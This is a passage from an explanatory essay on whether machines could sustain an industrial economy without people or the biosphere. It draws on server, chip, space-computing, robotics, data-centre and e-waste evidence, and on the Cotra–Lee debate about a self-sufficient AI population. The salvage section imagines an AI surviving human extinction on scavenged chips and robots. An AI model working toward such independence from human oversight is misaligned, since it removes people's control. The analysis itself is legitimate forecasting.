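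Others doubt that anyone would buy so many goods. One commenter on the series asked who would need a new car every other day. People replied that factories can go on building factories without consumers, and that rival states might expand production for an arms race. Binder similarly argues that some government would eventually allow robot factories, because a state that banned them would lose business to its neighbours. If the economy doubled annually, a country with a two-year lead would produce four times as much as its rivals.

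Binder's replies about chips and regulation are in tension. If chips were easy to mass-produce anywhere, governments would find it very hard to restrain growth. If only a few places could make them, those places could withhold them. Governments could also limit where panels were installed without banning robots, which would protect ecosystems and slow growth less than a ban would.

Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, writes that Binder has shown an industrial explosion is possible but has said very little about how likely it is. That is fair, since Binder assumes fully capable AI and calculates the maximum growth rate from there. The maximum could be right even if no economy ever came near it. Binder also assumes that machines could make every part they need, which NASA's designers tried to establish.

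The tables also can't show how much industry depends on the biosphere, because they record what businesses buy, and businesses don't pay for oxygen, rainfall or a stable climate. If panels replaced every forest in Binder's model, the accounts would include the lost timber but none of these other losses.

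## Experiments on what machines can withstand and repair

Business accounts leave out oxygen and a stable climate, but engineers have tested how machines run without some of what Earth provides. Microsoft kept servers in nitrogen for two years, NASA ran simple circuits at 500 °C for a year, and several companies are now putting AI chips into orbit. By contrast, the people inside a sealed greenhouse in Arizona needed other living things to keep them alive.

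### Servers without oxygen

In spring 2018, Microsoft's Project Natick lowered a steel cylinder holding 864 servers to the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands, 117 feet (36 metres) down. Dry nitrogen filled the sealed cylinder, and the cold sea cooled it. Microsoft raised it in July 2020 and reported that the servers had failed at one-eighth of the rate seen on land. TechRadar reported eight failures among 855 servers, or just under 1 percent in two years. At Microsoft's ratio, the same number of servers on land would have had about 64 failures.

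With only eight failures, luck could have changed the result by a factor of about two in either direction, but the gap would still be large. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft shelves its underwater data center* raises a more serious doubt about whether the two groups had similar hardware and workloads. AIwire (2020) reports that the land version had the same components, and Microsoft's project page calls it a control group, but neither gives the workloads.

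The Natick team thought the main causes were the nitrogen, which corrodes metal less than oxygen does, and the absence of people bumping into equipment. The experiment changed both at once, along with the humidity and the temperature swings, so it can't show how much each contributed. A sealed nitrogen room on land would help separate their effects. The servers didn't need oxygen, though, and may have lasted longer without it.

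People were needed to lower the cylinder and to raise it again. Each operation took a full day of unusually calm weather, with winches, robots and a special barge. Nobody repaired anything in between. The operators switched off servers that failed, and Microsoft expected to replace all the servers in such a data centre about every five years. The company later shelved the project, although the Chinese company Highlander has since placed data-centre modules on the seabed off Hainan.

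### Circuits at 500 °C

Ordinary chips stop working in great heat because silicon loses its ability to switch off. A transistor needs a region with few free electrons, so that it can block a current, but heat shakes electrons loose. Their number depends mainly on

e^(−E/2kT),

where E is the energy that frees an electron, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. E is about three times as large in silicon carbide as in silicon. At 500 °C, pure silicon therefore has roughly ten million times as many loose electrons as silicon carbide.

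Engineers at NASA's Glenn Research Center built silicon carbide circuits for places such as the surface of Venus, where the temperature is about 460 °C. Neudeck reports in *Yearlong 500 °C Operational Demonstration of Up-Scaled 4H-SiC JFET Integrated Circuits* that the circuits ran stably for a full year (8,760 hours) at 500 °C in ordinary air. Each chip had at least 175 transistors, up from 24 in the team's 2016 circuits.

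An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has 80 billion transistors, more than 450 million times as many as NASA's circuits. Silicon chipmakers took about 50 years to reach that number from 2,300. NASA's circuits also used more voltage, current and power than silicon chips that do the same job. NASA's circuits could read a sensor or help control a motor, but they couldn't run an AI model.

The result weakens Lovelock's claim that heat would give machines a reason to protect life, but only for simple circuits. A machine civilisation would still have to keep its AI chips cool, or spend a long time developing ones that work at high temperatures. The result also helps estimate how long more extravagant plans, such as dismantling Mercury, would take. At 500 °C (773 kelvins), the planet would radiate only about a third as much heat as at 1,000 kelvins, so dismantling it would take at least 36,000 years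 instead of 13,000.

### AI chips under radiation

The Earth's air and magnetic field protect chips on the ground from most cosmic radiation, and would still do so if the planet were lifeless. Chips in orbit lose much of that protection. Radiation gradually damages them by building up charge in their insulating layers, and a single particle can flip a bit and corrupt a calculation.

Google tested its own AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU), for both effects. Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) placed a working TPU and its host computer in a proton beam at a laboratory in California, as they report in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*. They expected a chip in low orbit, behind the equivalent of 10 millimetres of aluminium, to absorb about 150 rad (a unit of radiation dose) a year, or 750 rad over a five-year mission. The chip's memory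 began to behave irregularly after 2,000 rad, but one chip passed all the other tests up to 15,000 rad, the highest dose they tried.

Errors in calculation came much sooner. The chip made about one silent (undetected) error for every 17 rad, which would be about nine a year in orbit. One wrong answer in 3 million may not matter to a chatbot user, but a cluster of 10,000 chips would make a silent error about every six minutes, and an error during training could affect everything the model learned afterwards. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say this needs further study.

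Von Neumann's majority vote would correct most of these errors. If three chips did the same one-second task and made mistakes independently, two of them would fail together only about once in 100,000 years. This would take three times the hardware and power, and produce three times the heat. Voting on answers can also miss errors elsewhere in the system. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) lists a model's stored weights, its operating system and the software that schedules its work as places where these can occur, and recommends several layers of protection.

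Radiation-hardened chips exist, but *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) reports that they are several manufacturing generations behind and rules them out for affordable AI in orbit. So operators will probably use ordinary chips and plan for errors.

### Computing and cooling in orbit

Google launched a prototype satellite for Project Suncatcher on 1 October 2026. It carries four TPUs and generates up to one kilowatt of power. At the end of the month, the company announced that one of the chips had run Google's Gemma 4 model and sent down a short poem. Beals (2026), in *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*, calls the poem the first AI response from a data-centre TPU in orbit.

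Google's Suncatcher satellite can run only one TPU at a time. The power supply limits each run to about 20 minutes, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Google’s Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku*, but Rojas (2026), in *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*, gives a limit of 15 minutes and attributes it to heat. Tests of how the chips cope with heat and radiation were still to come at the start of November. Google hopes the satellite will last a year and plans to launch two linked satellites in 2027.

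The American start-up Starcloud had already flown an H100. *Space-CIM* (2026) describes this as the chip's first use in space, where it trained nanoGPT, a small language model. Starcloud has since raised $250 million (Deutscher 2026, *Starcloud raises $250M to build AI data centers in orbit*) and plans to send a prototype to the Moon in 2028 (Boyle 2026, *Starcloud’s AI computing payload will get a ride to lunar orbit*). On 1 December 2026, Nvidia announced a version of its Vera Rubin computing platform redesigned for space with SpaceX (Jewett 2026, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*). SpaceX intends to use it in its planned Starmind satellites.

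All of these satellites have to radiate their heat away. In Google's design, sealed pipes of fluid carry heat from the chips to radiator panels. At 60 °C, an ideal panel radiates about 700 watts per square metre from each side. Solar panels of the kind that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues assume produce about 270 watts per square metre, so one square metre of radiator can shed the power from about five square metres of solar panel. The radiators are smaller than the solar panels, but Travis Beals, who leads Suncatcher, told reporters that they are among the heaviest parts of the satellite.

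A satellite might not need separate radiators. A flat black panel that faces the Sun and radiates from both sides settles at about 58 °C. Chips mounted on the panel and powered by it hardly change its average temperature, because their electricity comes from sunlight the panel has already absorbed. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes a similar design. Engineers would then need to spread the heat evenly so that no chip gets much hotter than the panel. Chips that could run at 500 °C would make cooling easier, because a radiator at that temperature sheds about 29 times as much heat as one at 60 °C.

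Heat therefore does not prevent computing in space. These designs do not depend directly on the biosphere, but they depend heavily on factories and rockets. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues use SpaceX's Starlink satellites as a guide to weight, at 575 kilograms for 28 kilowatts. At that ratio, moving the 55 gigawatts that data centres now use into orbit would mean launching over a million tonnes, not counting AI chips and their radiators. That would take more than 5,600 flights of a rocket carrying 200 tonnes. If the satellites lasted five years, replacing them would take over 1,100 flights a year, compared with the roughly 180 a year that Google assumes in its forecast of cheap launches by 2035.

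Repair is harder in orbit too. Technicians replace failed TPUs by hand on Earth, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggest launching spares instead. As a rough estimate from Natick's failure rates, an operator who wanted 100 working servers after five years would have to start with about 120 at the land rate, or 102 at the undersea rate. To have 100 working after 50 years, the operator would need about 700 or 127. A small stock of spares can substitute for repair over a few years, but over several decades this works only if failures are very rare.

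### Robots that reuse parts

Robots might repair equipment by taking parts from machines that no longer work. Philippe Wyder and colleagues at Columbia University demonstrated a simple form of this in *Robot Metabolism* (2024; journal version 2025). They built robots from Truss Links, motorised rods that lengthen, shorten and attach to each other with magnets at each end. Six links make a tetrahedron that can move around.

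In one experiment, a tetrahedral robot shed a dead link and replaced it with one it found nearby. In others, structures that had broken apart on impact reassembled themselves. Robots could also grow by adding links, and the larger shapes could do things that a single link could not.

A person controlled the links from a keyboard in every physical experiment, sometimes by starting a preprogrammed sequence of movements. The experiments therefore tested whether the bodies could be rearranged, but did not test whether a robot could diagnose its own faults and decide what to do. Better AI might soon give robots that ability.

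Supplying the parts would be harder. People made the motors, batteries, electronics and magnets inside each link, and no robot repaired a broken link or built a new one. A group of these robots has almost no closure, much like the machine in NASA's thought experiment that only has to insert a fuse. Wyder and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that robot ecologies could sustain themselves "given a continued supply of robot material".

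Sharing parts could still help a lot. Suppose 100 tetrahedral robots start with six links each, and 5 percent of the working links fail every year. Without sharing, only about five robots would still have all six links after ten years. If the robots pooled their surviving links, they could keep about 60 complete. After 50 years they could keep only eight, and after a century probably none. Reuse delays the need for a factory, which might be valuable to a machine civilisation that had just lost its human technicians.

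### The oxygen in Biosphere 2

Unlike these tests, Biosphere 2 tried to keep people alive with a small copy of the living world. Eight people entered the sealed glass complex in Arizona in September 1991 and stayed for two years. The complex held farmland and several miniature ecosystems, including a rainforest and an ocean, and plants were supposed to renew the air.

The oxygen level in Biosphere 2 fell from 21 percent to 14 percent. According to a Macmillan textbook, about 7 tonnes of oxygen disappeared in a few months. Eight people would take almost three years to consume that much. The crew became exhausted and woke at night gasping for breath. Scientists from Columbia University found that microbes were using up the oxygen as they decomposed organic matter in the soil. The microbes released carbon dioxide, and the building's bare concrete absorbed much of it. This hid the scale of the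 problem and locked away oxygen that plants might otherwise have returned to the air. The crew planted fast-growing vines, but the managers eventually had to pump in oxygen from outside.

Mark Nelson, one of the Biosphere 2 crew, and colleagues write that small sealed systems have far less air and water in proportion to their living matter than the Earth does, so elements cycle through them much faster. By Macmillan's account, carbon cycled through Biosphere 2 in about three days, compared with years in the Earth's atmosphere. Biosphere 2 also held only roughly 5 tonnes of oxygen for each person inside, while the Earth has almost 150,000 tonnes for each person alive. If the Earth's soil microbes similarly used oxygen faster than plants produced it, it would take a very long time to affect anyone's breathing.

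Oxygen is fairly easy to replace. At 20 megajoules per kilogram of oxygen, splitting water for all eight people in Biosphere 2 would have taken about 1.6 kilowatts of electricity, less than many kettles use. Other equipment would have had to remove their carbon dioxide. The International Space Station makes oxygen by splitting water and has kept crews alive since 2000, though it still imports food and spare parts. The designers of Biosphere 2 had chosen the harder task of getting soil, plants, animals and people to balance one another.

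The experiment is therefore a warning for people who hope to live in sealed worlds like Bernal's globes. It would also matter to machines that needed or valued people and were considering replacing the biosphere, though not to machines that had no use for people. Simple equipment could make oxygen, but food would require either living crops and microbes or a new chemical industry. The Earth already supplies both oxygen and food, with reserves large enough to absorb most mistakes.

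### From a few years to centuries

Natick's servers ran well for two years on the seabed, but that gives little evidence of how they would perform in their fiftieth year. Memory cells and capacitors wear out, so a server that has reached 50 is probably much more likely to fail than a new one. Projecting the test's failure rate forward, which would leave half the servers working after about 150 years, therefore probably overestimates how long they would last. Testing more servers would give a better estimate of random failures, but engineers need a longer or harsher test to find out when wear sets in.

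Heat can speed up a test. Many kinds of damage happen faster at high temperatures, by a factor of

e^((E/k)(1/T₁ − 1/T₂)),

where T₁ is the normal temperature, T₂ is the test temperature, and E is now the energy that the damaging process needs to get going. With typical values of E, a year at 500 °C causes as much damage as somewhere between 400 years and a million years at 60 °C. NASA's circuits may therefore be able to last for centuries in mild conditions, as long as nothing else breaks them first. The range is so wide because the answer depends on which process causes the failure.

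In Google's radiation test, one TPU survived 15,000 rad, a century's dose in orbit, from a beam that could deliver that much in 15 minutes at its highest setting. But the chip did not go through a century of heating and cooling, and a slow dose may cause different damage from a fast one. The Voyager probes are better evidence of endurance. Both were still sending data more than 45 years after NASA launched them in 1977, without hands-on repair. Their computers are very simple, though, and their nuclear batteries are running down.

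A machine civilisation wouldn't need any server to last for centuries if it could keep making new ones. At Microsoft's rate of one replacement every five years, it would install 100 generations of servers in 500 years. Each generation would need working chip factories, which none of these experiments tried to build or run without people. Even if each replacement had a 99 percent chance of succeeding, the chance of all 100 succeeding would be only 37 percent.

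## Measurements of the industry that machines depend on now

People run every chip factory, so each new generation of servers still comes from human industry. That industry also supplies the power, cooling and spare parts that keep AI running. Energy agencies, companies and researchers now measure much of it.

### Power

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, equivalent to the average of 55 gigawatts that Gurses gives. The total grew by 17 percent that year, while use by data centres built for AI grew by 50 percent. The agency expects the total to reach about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or roughly 3 percent of the world's electricity. The share is larger in the United States, where Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, estimate that data centres used 4.7 percent of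 electricity in 2024 and could use 11.8 percent by 2030.

The largest AI data center in November 2026 was the New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. The site's computing equipment could draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the average electricity use of the city of San Diego. Colossus 2 came next at 946 megawatts, followed by OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene at 824. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Epoch AI works out some of these figures by examining the cooling equipment in satellite images, and expects about four in five to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

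Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Over the same period, better chips and software have cut the energy needed for a given AI task at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA. Total energy use rose anyway, because people ran more tasks and moved to agents and video generators, which can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a simple text query. So far Pueyo, who expected growth to use up any gain in efficiency, has been closer to right than Kurzweil, who expected efficiency to offset most of the growth.

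Much of the new power comes from natural gas. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that data centres get roughly 65 percent of their energy from nonrenewable sources, up from 60 percent in 2020. Companies that can't wait for a grid connection have installed their own gas turbines, and xAI brought a 140-megawatt data centre into service in 122 days this way. These sites need spare capacity because the load in an AI data centre can swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second, and turbines sometimes have to stop for maintenance. The IEA calculates that a site relying on its own gas plant would have to build 30 to 70 percent extra capacity.

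### Cooling water

Ostrovsky explains that in modern AI data centres, a liquid flows through metal plates on the chips, absorbs their heat and passes it to a separate stream of water, which carries it outdoors. Operators can then release the heat by evaporating water or by blowing air over dry radiators.

Evaporating a litre of water removes 2,500 kilojoules of heat, so a data centre cooled entirely by evaporation would use about 1.4 litres for each kilowatt-hour (3,600 kilojoules) of electricity. Amazon reports using 0.12 litres per kilowatt-hour in 2025, enough to remove at most 8 percent of the heat, and gives an industry average of 0.84 litres, enough for 58 percent. Amazon's data centres blow outside air past the servers about 90 percent of the time, and add water only when the air is warmer than about 29 °C.

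TechRadar's *Amazon reveals exactly how much water its data centers used last year* gives Google's figure as 1.15 litres. The comparison with Amazon is skewed in Amazon's favour because it covers all of Amazon's sites but only Google's AI-focused ones (Oladimeji, 2026). Google's total water consumption rose by 34 percent in 2025 to 10.9 billion gallons (41 billion litres), according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026).

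ITIF's *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026) cites an estimate that generating electricity for data centres uses about 12 times as much water as cooling their servers. This water cools gas and nuclear plants or evaporates from hydroelectric reservoirs. A machine economy that ran on solar panels would need almost none of it.

Water shortages are most serious in hot weather. A large data centre that cools by evaporation can need more than a million gallons (3.8 million litres) of water on a summer day, and some planned sites could need eight times that, according to *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026). Most of these data centres draw on local drinking-water systems, many of which are old and have little spare capacity. Danelski, writing for the University of California, reports a forecast that American data centres could need an extra 0.7 to 1.45 billion gallons a day of peak supply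 within four years, about as much as New York City uses.

Computing need not depend on fresh water permanently. Colossus 2 uses dry coolers, and Epoch AI (2026) expects the finished site to have about 1,390 megawatts of cooling capacity. Chillers also avoid evaporation, but Amazon says they typically use 25 to 35 percent more electricity. Desalination would require even less extra energy. At Kleidon's 4 kilojoules per litre, desalinating all the water that Google's AI sites use would add about 0.1 percent to their power demand, not counting the energy needed to pump it inland.

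### Chips and constant repairs

Servers need much more attention than pipes do. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports failures in a training job that ran on about 32,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common kind of AI chip. The job had 2.3 interruptions a day per thousand servers, or about nine a day in total if each server held eight GPUs. Hardware caused 78 percent of all interruptions, and faulty memory attached to the GPUs caused 23 percent of the total.

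The job still did useful work 95 to 97 percent of the time, partly because the operators quickly isolated faulty machines. Errors in the calculations were harder to deal with. Engineers traced 37 such interruptions to just seven servers, but the investigations took from several hours to several days. Failures also become more frequent as clusters grow, and *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 30 minutes.

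Many of these faults go away after a restart, but some need a new part. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's report of hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month in its AI clusters, with many failures requiring repair by the vendor. At those rates, half the hardware would be out of action within 14 to 34 months without repairs. The servers that Microsoft kept on land as a comparison for Project Natick failed at about 0.3 percent a month. The two companies may have counted failures differently, and AI hardware runs hotter and under heavier load than the ordinary servers in that test.

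New parts come from a few places. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML supplies the machines that print their finest patterns. Some of the materials for power electronics also come from only a few producers, notably in China. The IEA expects a shortage of the high-speed memory in AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027, and orders for gas turbines rose by 70 percent in 2025. The industry can't produce everything as fast as its customers want, even with billions of people available to help and over $400 billion of investment in 2025 from the largest technology companies.

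### What becomes of old electronics

The world threw away 62 million tonnes of electrical and electronic equipment in 2022, and official records show that 22.3 percent of it was properly collected and recycled, according to the Global E-waste Monitor (2024), a United Nations survey. If every material were recycled at that rate, an average atom would be used in only 1.3 products before it was lost. The true rate is higher because many scrap dealers recycle without keeping records, but they mostly take what is easy to sell. ITU (2024), the UN telecommunications agency, adds that recycling e-waste meets only about 1 percent of the demand for rare earth elements, which are used in the magnets of motors and hard drives.

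Recovery rates vary greatly among metals. The most complete survey is still the one by the industrial ecologist Thomas Graedel and colleagues for the United Nations Environment Programme in 2011. They estimated how much of each metal in discarded products of all kinds, not only electronics, returned to use as metal.

| Share recovered from discarded products | Examples |
|---|---|
| More than 50% | Iron, aluminium, copper, nickel, tin, lead, silver, gold |
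| 25–50% | Magnesium, molybdenum |
| 10–25% | Tungsten, ruthenium |
| 1–10% | Antimony |
| Less than 1% | Gallium, germanium, indium, tantalum, lithium, most rare earths |

Of the 60 metals in the survey, 34 fell into the last group. Even for precious metals, recycling rates in electronics are lower than the table suggests. People rarely throw gold jewellery away, which raises gold's average, but recyclers recovered only about 10 to 15 percent of the gold in electronics.

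Part of the explanation is chemical. Recyclers often melt circuit boards in copper smelters, where gold, silver and palladium dissolve in the molten copper and come out later in refining. Tantalum and the rare earths bind to oxygen instead and end up in the slag. Extracting them is possible but rarely profitable at present prices, because a phone or a server contains so little of them.

Growing sales also make the collection figures look worse. In 2024, the European Union collected 12.3 kilograms of e-waste per person, while companies sold 32.4 kilograms of new equipment per person (The Brussels Times, *EU's growing tech demand fuels e-waste surge, but collection lags behind*, 2026). The amount collected was 38 percent of that year's sales, but 68 percent of sales in 2015. Proper treatment is documented more often for batteries than for most electronics. UNITAR (2026), a UN training and research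 institute, found records of it for 57 percent of the 15.6 million tonnes of batteries discarded in 2024.

AI will add to electronic waste. A September 2026 report from the Basel Action Network, a campaign group, raised earlier estimates of AI's contribution by including whole servers and their power supplies (Heffernan, 2026, *Potential increase of AI-driven e-scrap higher than previously estimated*). But data centre equipment should be easier to recycle than household electronics. Data centre owners keep thousands of identical machines in one building, so recyclers don't have to collect them from households, and one robot could learn to dismantle them all.

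### Two disruptions by weather

Chipmakers melt silicon in bowls of extremely pure quartz. Mines around one small town, Spruce Pine in North Carolina, produce an estimated 70 to 90 percent of the world's supply of that quartz. In late September 2024, Hurricane Helene dropped about 60 centimetres of rain on the town, and both mining companies there stopped work. The mines suffered little damage, and the larger company, Sibelco, restarted production about two weeks later. Chipmakers and their suppliers had enough quartz in stock to carry on, and the flood had no noticeable effect on chip output, although many people had expected a shortage.

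Local roads, railway tracks and power lines were damaged much more than the mines, and crews from elsewhere helped to restore them. A machine population would need robots that could do this work on broken ground, as well as robots that could run a quartz plant. It would also need stocks of materials. Stocks of a material like quartz are cheap, but companies keep them small to save money.

Heat caused the second disruption, on 19 July 2022, when the temperature in England passed 40 °C for the first time on record and cooling systems failed in London data centres belonging to Google and Oracle. Google switched off some machines to protect them and had most services running again within about a day. Guy's and St Thomas', a London hospital trust, lost both its data centres the same afternoon and needed weeks to restore all its systems, many of which were old.

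Both operators faced the same weather, so the difference between a day and several weeks came from the age of the equipment and the number of engineers available. Engineers can build cooling for a 50 °C day if they expect one. A civilisation that warmed the planet by several degrees would have to replace or enlarge coolers in many places at once, before the hottest days arrived.

### Cotra's milestone

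Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the AI evaluation group METR, proposes a test for when machines could do all this themselves. They would have to form a self-sufficient AI population, able to keep copying itself indefinitely "if every human being suddenly dropped dead". The test depends on what machines are actually running as well as on what they can do, so a brilliant AI would fail it if people still did all the maintenance at its power stations.

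Cotra also lists what such a population would have to do. It would have to repair and eventually replace the power grid, chips and data centres. To grow, it would have to mine pure quartz, make wafers, etch chips, and build more data centres and power stations. It would have to find new sources of energy and materials as existing ones ran short. It would probably have to adapt to heat and pollution from its own industry, and it might have to prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, in which eruptions on the Sun disturb power grids. She expects all this to require new science, and thinks the hardware might end up as microscopic machines made of common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

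The list covers three of the four constraints: materials, energy and disruption of the planet. It doesn't include living systems, and in Cotra's test the people are gone but the forests and oceans remain.

In early 2026 she wrote that a self-sufficient population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, puts the chance at less than 10 percent within twenty years. His median is fifty years, and he gives a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens. The two explained their reasons in a debate moderated by Clara Collier, published as Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*

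### Bodies or brains

Lee thinks the robots on sale today are nowhere near matching the human hand, which has a great many touch sensors and can pick up something fragile without crushing it. He is even more concerned about durability. A prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades in all kinds of conditions and heals when it is cut.

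Cotra thinks humanoid robots' bodies may already be good enough, and that the robots aren't useful yet mainly because their software is poor. If so, many robots would be ready to use a breakthrough in AI. Manufacturers now make thousands or tens of thousands a year. If production started at 10,000 a year and doubled every year, ten years later factories would be making 10 million robots a year and would have made about 20 million in total. She guesses that keeping today's AI running takes tens of millions of people, so the number of robots would be of the same order.

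But they would be far too low if the robots kept breaking. If 10 million robots each had a motor fail after a week's work, they would need 520 million repairs a year. If one robot could do a repair in a day, about an eighth of the workforce would be repairing the rest, which a machine economy could manage. Supplying half a billion motors a year, each needing copper and magnets, would be harder. Lee suggests that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could still do most jobs if people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

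He also argues from how slowly robots have spread. Six years before the debate he visited Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches on a university campus, and thought they would soon be everywhere. The robots worked well, but the company has grown much more slowly than he expected, perhaps because of repairs and low profits. Self-driving cars took years to get from handling 99 percent of situations to handling nearly all of them. Even after a robot matched a human, he would expect it to take another 10 to 20 years before there were hundreds of millions of such robots.

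### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Lee also thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things like which setting stops a particular machine from producing faults. An AI would lack that knowledge too, unless it had already learned those jobs.

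Cotra expects that it would have, since companies would profit from training AI on this kind of work, and future systems may also learn well enough to fill the gaps by trial and error. Lee is less sure about the profit. He suspects that chip plants have already automated most of their routine work, so replacing the remaining staff might save salaries without producing many more chips. Collier and Cotra answer that trained staff are scarce wherever companies try to build new plants, and that AI developers already want more chips than TSMC can make.

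Cotra has the stronger argument about chip factories. Delivering lunches earned little, while a company that could staff new chip plants with robots would have customers waiting. But self-sufficiency depends on every step in the supply chain, including many where automation would earn little. Lee mentions people who climb telephone poles, crawl under buildings to connect cables, or stand ready at a mine in Chile for the 1 percent of the work that its machines can't do. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of a job and pay someone to do the rest. Cotra replies that general-purpose robots will take over these odd jobs together, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time.

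Part of their disagreement is about how well the robots would have to work. In a post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra observes that removing all the people from any major industry would still stop its output entirely. She uses "adequacy" for the first point at which machines could keep producing something without people, even if very little. Lee's timeline is for robots that are cheap and durable enough to compete with human workers. With no workers left, robots wouldn't have to cost less than human labour, so a machine population could survive with equipment that no company today would buy. But it would need to have enough robots already when it lost its people, and companies only build robots in large numbers if they are profitable.

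Lee says he would shorten his forecast if cheap, reliable humanoid robots spread quickly. Cotra says she would lengthen hers if robot learning stagnated, or if machines weren't taking over more of the work in chip plants and power stations within a few years. Both think an AI could direct a society of people wearing cameras and earpieces long before robots could replace those people, and Lee thinks the gap might be a decade or more.

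### Living on salvage

A small AI population might not need factories for a long time. Suppose every human died and one AI remained, as capable as an outstanding engineer, running on salvaged chips and solar panels and controlling two simple robots. The robots could collect more chips and panels from houses and data centres, and each new set would run another copy of the AI. If one robot broke, the other could repair it. Solar panels last about 30 years, and chips might last for decades if kept cool and free of dust. The AI could use that time to rebuild industry.

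If power grids failed within days or weeks, as fuel ran out and nobody repaired faults, any AI that depended on a large data centre would stop, but one that already had its own solar panels and batteries could keep running. How many it needed would depend on the size of the model. A server with eight powerful GPUs draws around 10 kilowatts, and a typical rooftop panel averages about 70 watts over the year, so each server would need some 140 panels, or the roofs of about seven houses. It would also need enough batteries to last the night, unless it shut down after dark.

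Even at failure rates like IBM's, spare chips could keep some machines running for decades. Smith and colleagues count just over 7 million AI chips shipped in 2024 alone. If 2 percent of the running chips failed each month and the spares stayed in dry storage without deteriorating, those 7 million could keep about 850,000 running for 30 years. At 5 percent a month, they could keep about 370,000 running. Smith and colleagues assume that AI servers last five years on average. They cite industry reports of one to three years in some places, but also clear evidence of servers that have run for more than five.

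Robots and batteries would probably be the weaker points. Lithium batteries lose capacity over 10 or 20 years even when unused, and the robots' motors and joints would wear out unless they were very sturdy. The AI could take motors from cars and appliances and power its robots through cables.

The salvaged hardware would eventually run out, so this population would fail Cotra's test unless it learned to make chips. It could aim for a much simpler chip industry than ours. Machines that draw circuits with a beam of electrons can match the detail of the best commercial equipment and are far easier to build, but they are too slow for companies that compete on cost. An AI with no competitors could build a warehouse full of them. Nobody has tried to supply computers this way. If Lee is right that restarting the present industry could take people decades, the salvaged chips might last about as long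 as the restart would take.

Such a population would have little use for the biosphere. It would need no mines, no food and hardly any water, and its waste heat would be negligible.

### An industry designed around people

Many of the industry's current needs reflect what is cheapest when people do the work. Factories have doors, lighting and clean air for their workers, and controls at the height of a human hand. Recyclers leave gallium and tantalum in the slag partly because recovering them would mean paying people to sort and dismantle the equipment first. Operators often replace AI servers because newer ones do more with the same power, so the usual five-year service life is partly a commercial decision. Robots that could work for the price of their electricity and parts would change all of these calculations.

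Amazon has shown that data centres' need for water can shrink quickly. It redesigned its servers to tolerate more heat and compared two identical data centres on the same campus. The one that ran warmer used about half as much water, and an analysis of thousands of hours of operation found no increase in failures. In northern Virginia, its largest region, the company cut water use by 42 percent in a year while demand for computing grew.

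Removing people could also reveal needs that no one has measured. Workers notice odd smells and noises, borrow parts from the plant next door and call someone who has seen the fault before, and none of this appears in a company's records. Cotra has called for a detailed map of everything that goes into AI, showing which jobs people do and which machines do, so that researchers could track how many people the whole system needs each year. Her figure of tens of millions of people, which Lee accepted, is a guess.

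## Evidence from Earth's history and from the sky

Records of industry go back a few centuries at most, too short to show how a planet or a civilisation changes over millions of years. Rocks and fossil soils cover billions of years of life and climate. Astronomers can also look for heat from any civilisation elsewhere that has grown far larger than ours.

### How living things cool the planet

Volcanoes add carbon dioxide to the air, and the weathering of rock removes it. *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026) describes the cycle. Carbon dioxide dissolves in rain, which reacts with silicate rocks, the most common kind. Rivers carry the products to the sea, where organisms build shells from them. The shells sink and become limestone. Crustal movement carries some of the limestone down to where heat releases the carbon dioxide, which returns to the air through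 volcanoes. Rock weathers faster in a warm climate, so the cycle acts as a thermostat, with a response time of about half a million years.

The thermostat would also work on a lifeless planet, because limestone forms without shells once seawater holds enough of the ingredients. But living things lower the temperature it maintains. Roots and microbes release acids, and plants hold soil in place, which keeps water in contact with the mineral grains. Respiration by roots and fungi keeps carbon dioxide in the soil at about ten times its level in the air. Mud also buries the carbon in some dead plants and plankton before they can rot. Deep-rooted plants cool the land by evaporating extra water, though much of the heat only moves to wherever the vapour condenses.

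In 1989, David Schwartzman and Tyler Volk estimated how hot the Earth would be if life did not speed up weathering. *How Organic Life Makes Earth Livable*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reported their finding that the heat would probably be intolerable. They calculated that a lifeless Earth would be about 15 °C warmer if life now speeds up weathering by a factor of 10, 30 °C warmer if the factor is 100, and 45 °C warmer if it is 1,000. The magazine Elhuyar gave the result as 50 °C, which is close only to the highest of these estimates.

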